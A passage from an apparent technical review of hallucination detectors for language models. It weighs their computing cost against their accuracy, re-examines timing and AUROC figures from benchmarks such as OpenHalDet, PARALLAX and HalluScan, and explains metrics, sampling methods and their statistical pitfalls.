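| Semantic entropy | 0.644 | 224.3 | 74.02 | 443.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore) | 0.792 | 224.3 | 103.96 | 444.0 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.734 | 224.3 | 0.87 | 452.9 |

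Six of the detectors that use five extra answers take between 434 and 444 seconds. Their scoring times differ by a factor of more than 3,000, but this barely affects the totals because generating the answers takes much longer than scoring them. The extra answers for 100 examples total about 22,400 tokens, so the model generated roughly 52 tokens per second. That is slow for a model this small on a powerful GPU, which suggests that the benchmark generated the answers one at a time. Batching would shorten all six times considerably.

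Cost@100 apparently excludes the time taken to generate the original answers. If these are about as long as the extra answers, generating 100 of them at the same speed would take around 87 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for perplexity. For probes, Cost@100 includes fitting, so dividing it by 100 does not give the time needed to check one more answer. Li and colleagues count input preparation, fitting and scoring, but not labelling.

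The benchmark may have counted the time spent generating the original answers for MIND but not for the other detectors. Fitting and scoring take only 0.5 of MIND's 84.3 seconds. The remaining 84 seconds are close to the estimated time for generating the original answers, and MIND reads hidden states from that generation. At 0.5 seconds, MIND would be the fastest detector in the table, which would put it on the frontier despite its low AUROC.

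### The missing samples in the SAR entry

SAR combines the probabilities of several answers, giving more weight to answers that resemble the others in meaning. It has the highest AUROC in the table, 0.848, and takes only 5.1 seconds. On these figures, the frontier consists of perplexity and SAR, and SAR dominates every other sampling method in the table.

SAR's listed cost of 5.1 seconds is almost certainly wrong. The same table gives SAR five extra answers and 224.3 extra tokens per example, the same as LN-Entropy, which takes 435.3 seconds. Generating all the extra tokens in 5.1 seconds would require about 4,400 tokens per second, 85 times the speed implied by the other entries. Li and colleagues also name generating extra answers as a main source of SAR's cost. In the caption to their plot of accuracy against cost, they call repeated-generation methods "consistently more expensive", which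 would not be true of SAR at 5.1 seconds.

A likely explanation is that the answers were already on disk. OpenHalDet shares extra answers between detectors and doesn't regenerate existing ones. If SAR ran after another sampling method, its measured time would have included little more than scoring. The column that should separate scoring from preparation can't be used to check this, because it has the same value as Cost@100 for every detector except MIND.

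LN-Entropy needs almost no time for scoring, so its 435.3 seconds are a good estimate of the time for generating the answers. Adding SAR's 5.1 seconds gives about 440 seconds, close to the 441.1 seconds for the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT, which has a similar scoring time. With this correction, and the other entries as published, the frontier is:

| Detector | Cost@100 (s) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
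| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0.773 |
| LN-Entropy | 435.3 | 0.815 |
| SAR | about 440 | 0.848 |

LN-Entropy joins the frontier because SAR is no longer faster. Their running times differ by only about 1%, so the practical choice is between perplexity and SAR. SAR improves on perplexity by 0.075, which takes 13% more time in the published table but about 98 times as long after the correction.

The improvement is uncertain because, with the benchmark's usual split, each cost run tests a detector on only about 20 answers per dataset. On the full test sets for the same four datasets, SAR's average lead over perplexity is about 0.03.

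### Training samples in the semantic entropy probe entry

The semantic entropy probe has the highest computational cost in the table, 452.9 seconds, for a different reason. The probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, which requires several answers to each training question. Once trained, it uses the hidden states for only one answer, but the table lists five extra calls per example, as if the probe had to sample answers every time it ran.

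Nearly all of the 452.9 seconds therefore belongs in $F$. The marginal cost is 0.87 ms for scoring, plus the time to obtain the hidden states. If obtaining them takes about as long as it does for SAPLMA, the total is roughly 47 ms per answer, or just under 5 seconds per 100. The probe would then take about as long as perplexity, instead of 100 times as long. It still isn't on the frontier, because perplexity is slightly faster and has a higher AUROC in this table.

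Fitting time can still matter, because a probe meant for real use would need more training questions than these runs had. At the benchmark's speed, generating five answers to each of 10,000 questions would take about 12 hours. Spread over a million answers, that adds about 44 ms per answer, almost as much as the marginal cost. Over 100 million answers, it adds less than half a millisecond per answer.

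It is also unclear which version of the probe Li and colleagues timed. They describe training it directly on labels of correct and hallucinated answers, which requires no extra answers even for fitting. But in the cost table they call the detector "SEP-SE", which may refer to a version trained on semantic entropy.

### What a cost figure must state

To compare two cost figures, a reader needs the following information about each:

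- The model that wrote the answers, any other model the detector runs, and the hardware and software used for timing.
- The typical length of the prompts and answers, and the number of extra answers and tokens generated for each one checked.
- Whether the figure includes generating the original answer. If it is a percentage of generation time, the generation time itself.
- Which inputs were already stored when the clock started, and how much storage they need.
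- The batch size, whether the extra answers ran in parallel, and whether the time is the wait for one answer or an average over many.
- The peak memory the detector adds.
- The cost of fitting, including the number of labels and how they were obtained, and the number of answers over which that cost is spread.

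## What counts as accuracy

In OpenHalDet's timing runs, SAR was the most accurate detector but took about 98 times the computing time of perplexity. On the benchmark's full test sets, SAPLMA is more accurate than SAR and needs about as much computing time as perplexity, so there is little reason to spend the extra time on SAR. Accuracy figures can be as unreliable as timing figures. An AUROC may come from too few answers, or from answers whose wording reveals the label. Even a precise AUROC may not show how a detector performs at the one threshold a service will use.

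### Thresholds that nobody would use

AUROC takes in every threshold, including those that would flag half of all correct answers. Consider two invented detectors, each tested on 100 hallucinated and 100 correct answers:

- Detector A gives 60 of the hallucinated answers higher scores than any correct answer, and scores everything else at random.
- Detector B gives 60 of the correct answers lower scores than any hallucinated answer, and scores everything else at random.

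With A, a randomly chosen hallucinated answer has a 60% chance of being one that always outscores a correct answer. Otherwise it does so half the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80. The same sum applies to B, so the two detectors tie. Their operating points are very different:

| Correct answers wrongly flagged | Hallucinations caught by A | Hallucinations caught by B |
|---|---|---|
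| 5% | 62% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 68% | 50% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

A service that withholds flagged answers can't withhold 40% of its correct ones, so it should use A. A hospital that has staff check every flagged answer, and must not miss an error, might prefer B. A service like this should look at the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 5% or 1%. A hospital like this should look at the false positive rate when the detector catches 95% of hallucinations, which is 87.5% for A and 38% for B. Li and colleagues include this second measure, but their main comparison uses AUROC.

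Measuring a detector reliably at a low false positive rate requires a test set with many correct answers. With 150 correct answers, a 5% rate allows only seven false alarms, so a few answers with unusual scores can change the threshold a lot. A threshold that flags 5% of those 150 answers might flag from about 2% to 10% of correct answers in use.

AUROC can also be unfair to a detector that gives only a yes or no. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares TokenHD, which gives every token a graded score, with critics, language models that mark passages as wrong. The tokens a critic marks score 1 and the rest score 0, so its AUROC is the average of its true positive rate and one minus its false positive rate. A critic that catches 70% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly marks 10% of the others gets 0.80.

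A graded detector with the same operating point could have a higher AUROC. If it also caught 45% of hallucinations at a false positive rate of 2% and 90% at a rate of 40%, its AUROC would be about 0.86. TokenHD-8B's AUROC is 0.04 to 0.09 higher than the strongest critic's on the paper's four benchmarks. That lead is useful to someone who wants a choice of thresholds, but it doesn't show that TokenHD is better at the critic's operating point.

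### How common hallucinations are

Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated. If $\pi$ is the share of all answers that are hallucinated, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

At a false positive rate of 5%, detector A has a precision of 93% when half of all answers are hallucinated. The precision falls to 58% when one answer in ten is hallucinated and to 11% when one in a hundred is. The AUROC is 0.80 in all three cases. Test sets often contain equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, so a detector's precision may be much lower in use than in the test.

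Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against the true positive rate. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* prefers AUPRC for tokens because only a few tokens in a typical answer are hallucinated. An AUPRC is hard to interpret without the share of hallucinated answers, since random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to that share.

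*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tests detectors on models that answer questions about medical images, shows how much the choice of metric matters. One version of SelfCheckGPT has nearly the same AUPRC on MedGemma 4B (0.77) and LLaVA-Med 7B (0.76), but its AUROC is 0.50 on MedGemma and 0.76 on LLaVA-Med. MedGemma hallucinated in 76.5% of its answers, so random scores would have had about the same AUPRC on that model.

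### The standard error of an AUROC

An AUROC from a small test may be far from the value that a much larger test would give. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_h$ hallucinated and $n_c$ correct answers, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_h-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_h\, n_c}},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

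$Q_1$ estimates the probability that two random hallucinated answers both score higher than one random correct answer. $Q_2$ estimates the probability that one random hallucinated answer scores higher than both of two random correct answers. The formula needs both because each answer's score affects every pair that includes it.

For 150 hallucinated and 150 correct answers and an AUROC of 0.85, $Q_1$ is 0.739 and $Q_2$ is 0.781. The numerator is 11.33 and the denominator is 22,500, so the standard error is 0.022. The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the AUROC, which gives 0.85 ± 0.04. If the 22,500 pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.002. Halving the range takes about four times as many answers.

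Many published results rest on few test answers. Li and colleagues give bootstrap ranges for some of their results on Llama 3.2 3B. For perplexity on TriviaQA, with 1,964 answers, the range is 0.813 to 0.849. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with only 33 test answers, the range is 0.296 to 0.774, which is almost no evidence of whether perplexity works there. The ranges also leave out some sources of variation, because Li and colleagues did not regenerate the answers, relabel them or refit the detectors.

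Some scores seem to come from very small tests. For Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, self-evaluation has an AUROC of 0.9688 and SAPLMA has 0.9531. These are 62/64 and 61/64, and the other detectors' scores are also multiples of 1/64, or halfway between two when there are ties. The test therefore seems to have had only 64 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, which could mean eight answers of each kind. The benchmark's averages still give this dataset the same weight as any other.

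### OpenHalDet's small and full tests

The AUROCs in OpenHalDet's cost table come from only about 20 test answers per dataset. The benchmark also has full results for the same model on the same four datasets. This table compares the averages for six detectors:

| Detector | Cost runs | Full test sets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.583 | 0.725 | +0.142 |
| MIND | 0.629 | 0.725 | +0.096 |
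| PRISM | 0.682 | 0.701 | +0.019 |
| Perplexity | 0.773 | 0.673 | −0.100 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.815 | 0.701 | −0.114 |
| SAR | 0.848 | 0.704 | −0.144 |

With the full results, the frontier consists of perplexity and SAPLMA, which takes 0.1 seconds longer per 100 examples. SAPLMA dominates SAR and LN-Entropy, the two detectors that looked best in the timing runs. MIND's AUROC is just 0.0003 below SAPLMA's, and if MIND takes 0.5 seconds, as seems likely, it dominates perplexity. This comparison leaves out the resources needed to obtain labels for SAPLMA and MIND. It also combines AUROCs from fully trained probes with fitting times measured on much less data, although the time per additional example should hardly change.

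Chance accounts for much of the difference. With ten hallucinated and ten correct answers and a true AUROC of 0.70, the standard error is 0.12 for one dataset and 0.06 for the average of four, so the 95% range for the average is about ±0.12. The detectors also share sampling errors because they all scored the same few answers. All ten detectors that need no training did better in the cost runs, by 0.04 to 0.14, so those answers were probably easy for them.

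SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM did worse in the cost runs, probably because they had only about 60 labelled answers to train on. In *PARALLAX*, SAPLMA needed about 250 to get close to its best AUROC on TruthfulQA. A small cost run is therefore biased against trained probes, as well as noisy.

OpenHalDet also appears to use the test answers to choose the direction of each score, reversing the scores when a detector rates hallucinated answers lower than correct ones. None of its main results is below 0.5, although useless detectors should fall below that about half the time. Reversing the scores adds little to a useless detector's average result on a large test, but with only ten hallucinated and ten correct answers, it would raise that average from 0.5 to about 0.61. In actual use, an operator can make this correction only with labelled answers to check the direction.

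### Benchmarks that give away the label

A detector can also get a high AUROC because of a flaw in the test. *PARALLAX* argues that this has happened with four of its six datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA. For these datasets, the researchers put a correct answer and a hallucinated one into the prompt instead of having the model write its own, so a detector might learn to recognise differences in wording that have nothing to do with what the model knows.

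The paper tests for this with a control that never runs the language model. The control represents each answer by its words, giving more weight to rare ones, and measures the similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. It reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on the medical set MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The paper treats a detector's result as suspect if it is within 0.05 of the control's.

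The control is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that a detector exploits the flaw. It uses the reference answer, which a detector in use wouldn't have, and the published formula doesn't show how correct answers are scored. Some detectors also don't benefit from the flaw. SAPLMA, for example, has an AUROC of only 0.54 on HaluEval, while DRIFT-concat has 0.95. This may be because DRIFT-concat averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, which could preserve more of the answer's wording than the single token SAPLMA uses.

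A more direct test had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. *PARALLAX* attributes the fall to the flaw, but the new test also replaced ChatGPT's invented errors with the model's own, which may be harder to detect. The size of the fall is uncertain too, because another table in the paper gives DRIFT's original score as 0.910. A score of 0.62 is still the better guide to how DRIFT would perform in a service, where the model writes the answers.

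The flaw would change which detector to choose. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA is on the frontier, but DRIFT-concat and DRIFT are not. If the paper's timings carry over to HaluEval, the frontier there consists of DRIFT-logp, DRIFT-concat and DRIFT, and SAPLMA is both slower and far less accurate than DRIFT-logp.

Even the TruthfulQA frontier is weaker evidence than it looked. DRIFT-logp, the fast option, has an AUROC of 0.615 there, below the control's 0.69. SAPLMA beats the control by only 0.06. DRIFT and DRIFT-concat are within 0.05 of the control, so they fail the paper's own rule, although the paper counts their results as genuine. HaluBench is better evidence for SAPLMA, which reaches 0.911 there, compared with 0.77 for the control.

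### Differences between tasks

In OpenHalDet's full results for Llama 3.2 3B, the best detector changes from task to task. The highest of the six scores in each row is in bold:

| Task | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | SAR | SAPLMA | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.760 | **0.784** |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.621 | 0.592 | 0.606 | 0.523 | **0.703** | 0.629 |
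| Summaries | 0.579 | 0.593 | **0.700** | 0.539 | 0.566 | 0.594 |
| Mathematics | 0.666 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.765 | **0.790** |
| Code | 0.544 | **0.774** | 0.562 | 0.693 | 0.732 | 0.655 |
| Tool use | 0.658 | 0.596 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.858 | **0.880** |
| Multilingual reading | 0.791 | 0.522 | 0.749 | **0.803** | 0.680 | 0.751 |

The value of extra computation varies just as much across tasks. Self-evaluation, which takes one extra call, scores 0.23 higher than perplexity on code but 0.27 lower on multilingual reading. On summaries, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scores 0.12 higher than perplexity using five extra answers, while SAR scores lower than perplexity using the same five. An average over all tasks would hide these differences.

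### The disagreement over RAGTruth

RAGTruth tests whether a model's answers stick to the documents it was given, and two benchmarks give conflicting results on whether detectors work on it. *PARALLAX* reports that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57, with SAPLMA at about 0.465. If that is right, none of them is worth the computation for this task. Li and colleagues, however, report 0.70 to 0.78 for SAPLMA across four models, and Zeng and colleagues report up to 0.846 for their own detector, HalluGuard.

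Noise can't explain a gap this large. *PARALLAX* uses 500 RAGTruth answers and says it holds out 20% of each dataset for testing. On a test of 100 answers, a detector that guesses at random would usually have an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 would very rarely score as low as 0.465. The true uncertainty may be smaller, because the paper's ranges for other datasets are too narrow for a test on a fifth of the answers. On TruthfulQA, for example, SAPLMA's range is ±0.023, while the Hanley–McNeil formula gives ±0.053 for a fifth of the dataset and ±0.024 for all of it.

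The choice of score direction can't explain the gap either, since reversing a score of 0.465 gives only 0.535. The studies differ in several other ways:

| | *PARALLAX* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to 4 bits | Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Source of labels | Human experts | GPT-4o-mini, using reference answers |
| Answers | Described as freely generated, with RAGTruth's expert labels | Newly written by the model under test |
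| SAPLMA's input | Last token, at a layer chosen by cross-validation | Final layer by default |
| SAPLMA's classifier | Logistic regression | Small neural network |

The source of the answers may matter most. RAGTruth's expert labels are older than Llama 3.3 70B, so they must describe other models' answers. If *PARALLAX* ran Llama over those stored answers, the hidden states show how Llama processes another model's mistakes, which may differ from how it makes its own. If *PARALLAX* used new answers from Llama but kept the old labels, the labels would not match the answers, and any detector would be expected to score near chance. It is unclear from the paper's description which of these happened.

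Automatic labels could also inflate the two higher results. GPT-4o-mini may be more likely to mark certain kinds of answer as hallucinated, such as long ones, and a probe trained on its labels could learn that bias. Zeng and colleagues also use automatic labels, based on either overlap with a reference answer or a language model's judgement. Of the three results, only the near-chance one uses expert labels. Running SAPLMA on one model's own answers, with both expert and automatic labels, would help separate these explanations.

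The two benchmarks give more similar results for sampling methods. SelfCheckGPT scores 0.54 on RAGTruth in *PARALLAX*. In Li and colleagues' results, its entailment version beats perplexity on only one of four models, by 0.005, and SAR beats it on only one, by 0.009. Generating extra answers therefore seems to improve accuracy too little to justify the computation for this task. SAPLMA beats perplexity on all four models, by 0.03 to 0.08, without generating extra answers.

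One entry in *PARALLAX* contradicts both this pattern and the paper's stated ceiling. Its results tables give an AUROC of 0.78 on RAGTruth for a method called activation variance, which generates ten answers and trains a probe on how much their hidden states vary. The text doesn't mention this score, and the row for the best result on each dataset lists 0.57. (PRISM's 0.39 is also outside the stated range, at the other end.)

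If the 0.78 is correct, generating ten extra answers gives a large improvement on a task where every method in the paper that uses less computation fails. One reason to doubt it is that the same method scores 0.27 on TruthfulQA. This is strange because a probe trained on labels should have learned which direction to score in. *PARALLAX* attributes the low score to the model repeating common myths with little variation, but that doesn't explain why the probe failed to learn the reversed pattern.

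## What output-based detectors cost

Output-based detectors range from a short calculation on saved token probabilities to methods that need several more answers from the model.

### Token probabilities

For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ to a prompt $x$, perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right).$$

Dividing by $L$ stops long answers from scoring high just because they have more tokens. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) tested a similar score, the log-probability of the answer, on three models and four datasets. Its AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.70, a useful baseline for methods that need more compute.

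Length-normalised entropy takes the same average over $K$ sampled answers, where sample $k$ has $L_k$ tokens:

$$\text{LN-entropy} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{t=1}^{L_k}\log p\left(y^{(k)}_t \mid y^{(k)}_{<t}, x\right).$$

The formula takes barely more computation than perplexity, but the method took nearly 100 times as long as perplexity in OpenHalDet because the model has to write $K$ more answers.

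### Asking the model about its answer

Stated confidence takes one extra call and a few tokens. If the model gives a confidence of $c$, the score is $1-c$.

Li and colleagues use the probability of the label "False" as the score for self-evaluation, also known as P(True). In principle this takes a single pass, because the detector needs only the probabilities for the next token. But they measured 68 tokens per answer, which suggests that their implementation let the model keep writing, so a version that stops after the single pass could be much faster.

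How well self-evaluation works depends heavily on the model. In tests by Ciosek and colleagues, its AUROC was below chance on all four datasets for Llama 2 7B (0.44 to 0.47), but reached 0.65 to 0.84 for Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, one self-evaluation call to Mistral scored 0.731. Semantic entropy, which the next part explains, scored 0.718 with three sampled answers and 0.762 with five.

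### Comparing several answers

The remaining methods have the model answer the same question $K$ more times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. If the model is guessing, its guesses should vary. Suppose the question is where the pianist Clara Schumann was born, and the five samples are:

- A: "Leipzig."
- B: "She was born in Leipzig."
- C: "The city of Leipzig."
- D: "Dresden."
- E: "She was born in Bonn."

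**Lexical similarity** measures shared wording. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If that sequence has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the similarity is $2\ell/(m+n)$, and the hallucination score is one minus the average similarity. This takes almost no computation beyond generating the samples, but the score can be badly wrong. B and E contradict each other but have a similarity of 0.8 because they share four of their five words. A and B agree, yet their similarity is only 0.33.

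**SelfCheckGPT**, in its entailment version, compares meanings. It uses an entailment model, a small classifier that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{sample } k \text{ contradicts the answer}).$$

If the user received "Dresden", four of the five samples contradict it and the score is about 0.8. If the user received "Leipzig", the score is about 0.4. A longer answer needs a separate comparison between each of its sentences and each sample, so ten sentences and five samples take 50 calls to the entailment model.

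**Semantic entropy** looks at how the samples spread over different meanings:

1. Sample $K$ answers.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Take the share of answers in each group, $p_c$, as the probability of that meaning.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$.

A, B and C form one group, and D and E each form their own. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. The formula doesn't include the answer the user received, so "Leipzig" and "Dresden" both score 0.95. Semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the question, and unlike SelfCheckGPT it can't distinguish between good and bad answers to the same question.

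Five answers make ten pairs, so checking each pair in both directions takes 20 entailment calls. A detector can avoid some of these calls by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group, which leaves five pairs here, or ten calls. If every answer has a different meaning, the detector still has to check all ten pairs.

The table counts the additional work for a one-sentence answer:

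| Detector | Extra output from the model | Entailment calls, $K=5$ | Entailment calls, $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | none | 0 | 0 |
| Self-evaluation | one token | 0 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | a few tokens | 0 | 0 |
| LN-entropy | $K$ answers | 0 | 0 |
| Lexical similarity | $K$ answers | 0 | 0 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | $K$ answers | 5 | 10 |
| Semantic entropy | $K$ answers | up to 20 | up to 90 |

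*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a second version of semantic entropy, which weights each answer by its probability instead of counting all answers equally. This version needs token probabilities but no extra generation. Ciosek and colleagues found that neither version was consistently better.

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested whether comparing the meanings of sampled answers is worth the extra computation. They ran 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, compressed to 4 bits, on TriviaQA. With five samples, lexical similarity scored higher than semantic entropy on Llama (0.836 against 0.691) and slightly lower on Qwen (0.873 against 0.892). The lexical method compares the answer with the same five samples, so it saves only the entailment calls, although the paper describes it as needing no sampling.

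The result is weak evidence either way because only 12 of Llama's 200 answers and 5 of Qwen's counted as correct, which makes the ranges very wide. Models of this size usually do far better on TriviaQA. The labelling relied mainly on exact matches with a reference answer, so it may have rejected correct answers worded as full sentences.

### The number of samples

Changing $K$ gives a single method its own accuracy-cost curve. Ciosek and colleagues generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset and then computed semantic entropy from small subsets. These are their AUROCs for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA:

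| Samples | Semantic entropy from counts | Their Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.699 | 0.768 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| 6 | 0.783 | 0.795 |
| 7 | 0.782 | 0.795 |

A single sample always forms one group, so its entropy is zero. The second sample raises the AUROC by 0.2, while the sixth and seventh together add less than 0.01. More samples add little once the earlier ones have shown most of the disagreement. For example, if a model gives one meaning 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two samples agree 68% of the time and hide the uncertainty. Five samples all agree 33% of the time, and ten all agree 11% of the time.

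A small $K$ also limits the choice of threshold. With two samples, the entropy can take only two values, one for agreement and one for disagreement, so the detector has just one useful operating point. With five samples, the entropy can take seven values.

The benefit of the same five samples varies between models. On TriviaQA, they outperform the answer's log-probability, which needs no extra computation, by 0.16 for Llama 3.2 but by only 0.016 for Mistral Small.

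The Bayesian estimate does better by using information that the counts leave out. Suppose a single sample is "Leipzig", and the model gives that exact answer a probability of 0.7. The group containing it must then have a probability of at least 0.7, so the entropy can't be very high. The method combines such limits with the counts and with a prior for how many meanings a question tends to have, which it learns from 200 training questions. On average it matches the usual estimates with 59% of the samples they use. On the TriviaQA figures above, it is more accurate with two samples than counting is with three (0.738).

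A detector can also sample only until its estimate is precise enough, so that hard questions get more samples than easy ones. This reduces the total work but may increase latency, because the detector has to process each answer before it stops or requests another, whereas a fixed set of ten samples can run as one batch.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models. Each sample from these models takes a lot of compute because they write out long working before answering. Combining a model's stated confidence with the agreement between two samples gave a higher AUROC than either signal alone did with many more samples.

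### Mistakes that the model repeats

Drawing more samples does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question for most of their seven datasets. For 39% to 99% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, all the samples were grouped as having the same meaning. Semantic entropy is then zero, the same as for a question that the model answers correctly every time. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. Increasing the number of samples from 3 to 20 did not consistently improve detection, although ten was best on average.

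Some of that apparent agreement may come from the grouping method. To avoid pairwise entailment calls, Pawar and colleagues convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers whose embeddings are close. This takes only one embedding per answer, but two financial summaries that differ in a single figure can have nearly identical embeddings. On their set of financial summaries, a version that uses the degree of similarity instead of groups scored 0.75 with GPT-5.4, while ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.49, so the samples did differ in ways that the grouping discarded. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, the same version scored below chance.

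A different correction estimates how many meanings the samples missed. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that this improves error detection with few samples. One common formula multiplies the number of groups by $K/(K-n_1)$, where $n_1$ is the number of answers alone in their group. For the Schumann example, it gives 3 × 5/3, or five meanings instead of three. If all the answers are in one group, the estimate is still one, so the correction can't help when every sample repeats the same mistake.

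Token probabilities from existing samples can sometimes improve detection. Pawar and colleagues propose a score based on them, called TopK. GPT-5.4 returned only the probability of each chosen token, so for that model the score measures only how much the average log-probability varies between the ten sampled answers. It beat ordinary semantic entropy on all seven datasets, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81. The probabilities are therefore worth using when ten samples have already been generated and their probabilities are available. The datasets have only 30 to 200 questions each, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

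Tool calls are a particularly bad case. When an AI agent calls a tool, such as a payment function, it writes a function name and arguments in a fixed format, and a wrong call can run before anyone checks it. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The study reports AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62 for token log-probabilities and for agreement between five samples, at five times the inference cost. (That multiple must refer to sampling, since the log-probabilities come with the original call.)

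Detectors that read attention patterns or hidden states did far better with a single pass. The best reached 0.957 at 3 billion parameters, 0.888 at 8 billion and 0.917 at 14 billion, though a different kind of detector led at 8 billion. For this task, sampling is slower and much less accurate than reading the model's internals.

### Sampling from a diffusion model

Drawing $K$ samples from a diffusion model takes $K$ full denoising runs, each starting from a fully masked sequence, because the runs may reveal different tokens from the first step. If one run takes 25 steps, five extra samples take 125 forward passes.

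Each pass covers every position, so generating a 100-token answer in 25 passes means processing 2,500 positions, and generating five such answers means processing 12,500. An autoregressive model would process only 500 new tokens for the same five answers.

Starting the extra runs from a half-finished sequence would save steps. But if the model never changes a token after revealing it, all the samples would share the tokens already in place. If the first half of the run had produced "Dresden", every sample would contain "Dresden", and the detector would measure agreement caused by the shared starting sequence.

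### HalluScan's frontier

*HalluScan*'s frontier runs from an entailment model (AUROC 0.584 with no extra passes) to self-evaluation (0.688 with five). The paper abbreviates self-evaluation as "SE" and semantic entropy as "SemE". Semantic entropy scored only 0.527, even after its scores were reversed. Before the reversal, it rated correct answers as slightly riskier than hallucinated ones.

The call counts reported for self-evaluation and the entailment method are both doubtful. The paper defines self-evaluation as having the model rate each claim in its answer from 1 to 10, which should take one call, not five. The entailment method is listed as needing no calls, but it uses a prompted language model to split each answer into claims, so it should need at least one. If each takes one call of similar length, self-evaluation is the better choice because it is more accurate and uses about the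 same compute.

A bigger problem is that the AUROCs pool answers from three datasets in which 93%, 74% and 2.5% of the answers are hallucinated. A detector that ignored the answer and only recognised which dataset the question came from would get a pooled AUROC of about 0.91. The pooled figures therefore partly reflect how a detector's scores differ between datasets.

Averaging the AUROC over separate combinations of model and dataset avoids this. Self-consistency, which measures agreement between five samples, then has the highest average at 0.686, followed by self-evaluation at 0.627. The entailment method averages about 0.48, based on the differences the paper reports, which is no better than guessing. With these averages, the entailment method is no longer on the frontier, and self-evaluation stays on it only if it takes less computation than five passes.

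### Small models that check the text

An entailment model can also compare an answer directly with a source document, without any samples. The compute this takes doesn't depend on the size of the model that wrote the answer. The method requires a source and tests only whether that source supports the answer.

Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested detectors of this kind on HaluEval, using only a laptop's processor. The times below come from their throughput figures:

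| Detector | Time per answer (ms) | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 1 | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| BERTScore | 16 | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 |
| Embedding similarity | 17 | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
| Entailment | 256 | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| Similarity and entailment | 270 | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |

On question answering, ROUGE-L scores higher than the entailment model, which takes over 200 times as long. But the three overlap methods count *more* overlap with the source as a sign of hallucination. This works on HaluEval because ChatGPT wrote its false answers to sound plausible, and they tend to repeat more of the source than the correct ones do. In a real service, the same rule would flag answers that quote the source accurately. The combined detector uses similarity in the same direction, so its lead over entailment may also come from this quirk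 of the dataset, and the entailment score of 0.795 is probably the safer guide.

The entailment model scored low on summaries because it read only the first 800 characters of each document, while the typical document has about 3,500. Doubling the limit to 1,600 raised its AUROC from 0.567 to 0.629. At 3,200, its AUROC fell to 0.577 because many inputs were longer than the model is configured to handle.

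Faujdar and Kadvani got a better result by splitting the document into chunks and comparing every sentence of the summary with every chunk. They kept each sentence's score for its best-supporting chunk and averaged those scores across the summary. This method scored 0.683, but it needs about 20 times as many entailment calls and takes roughly five seconds per summary on the laptop.

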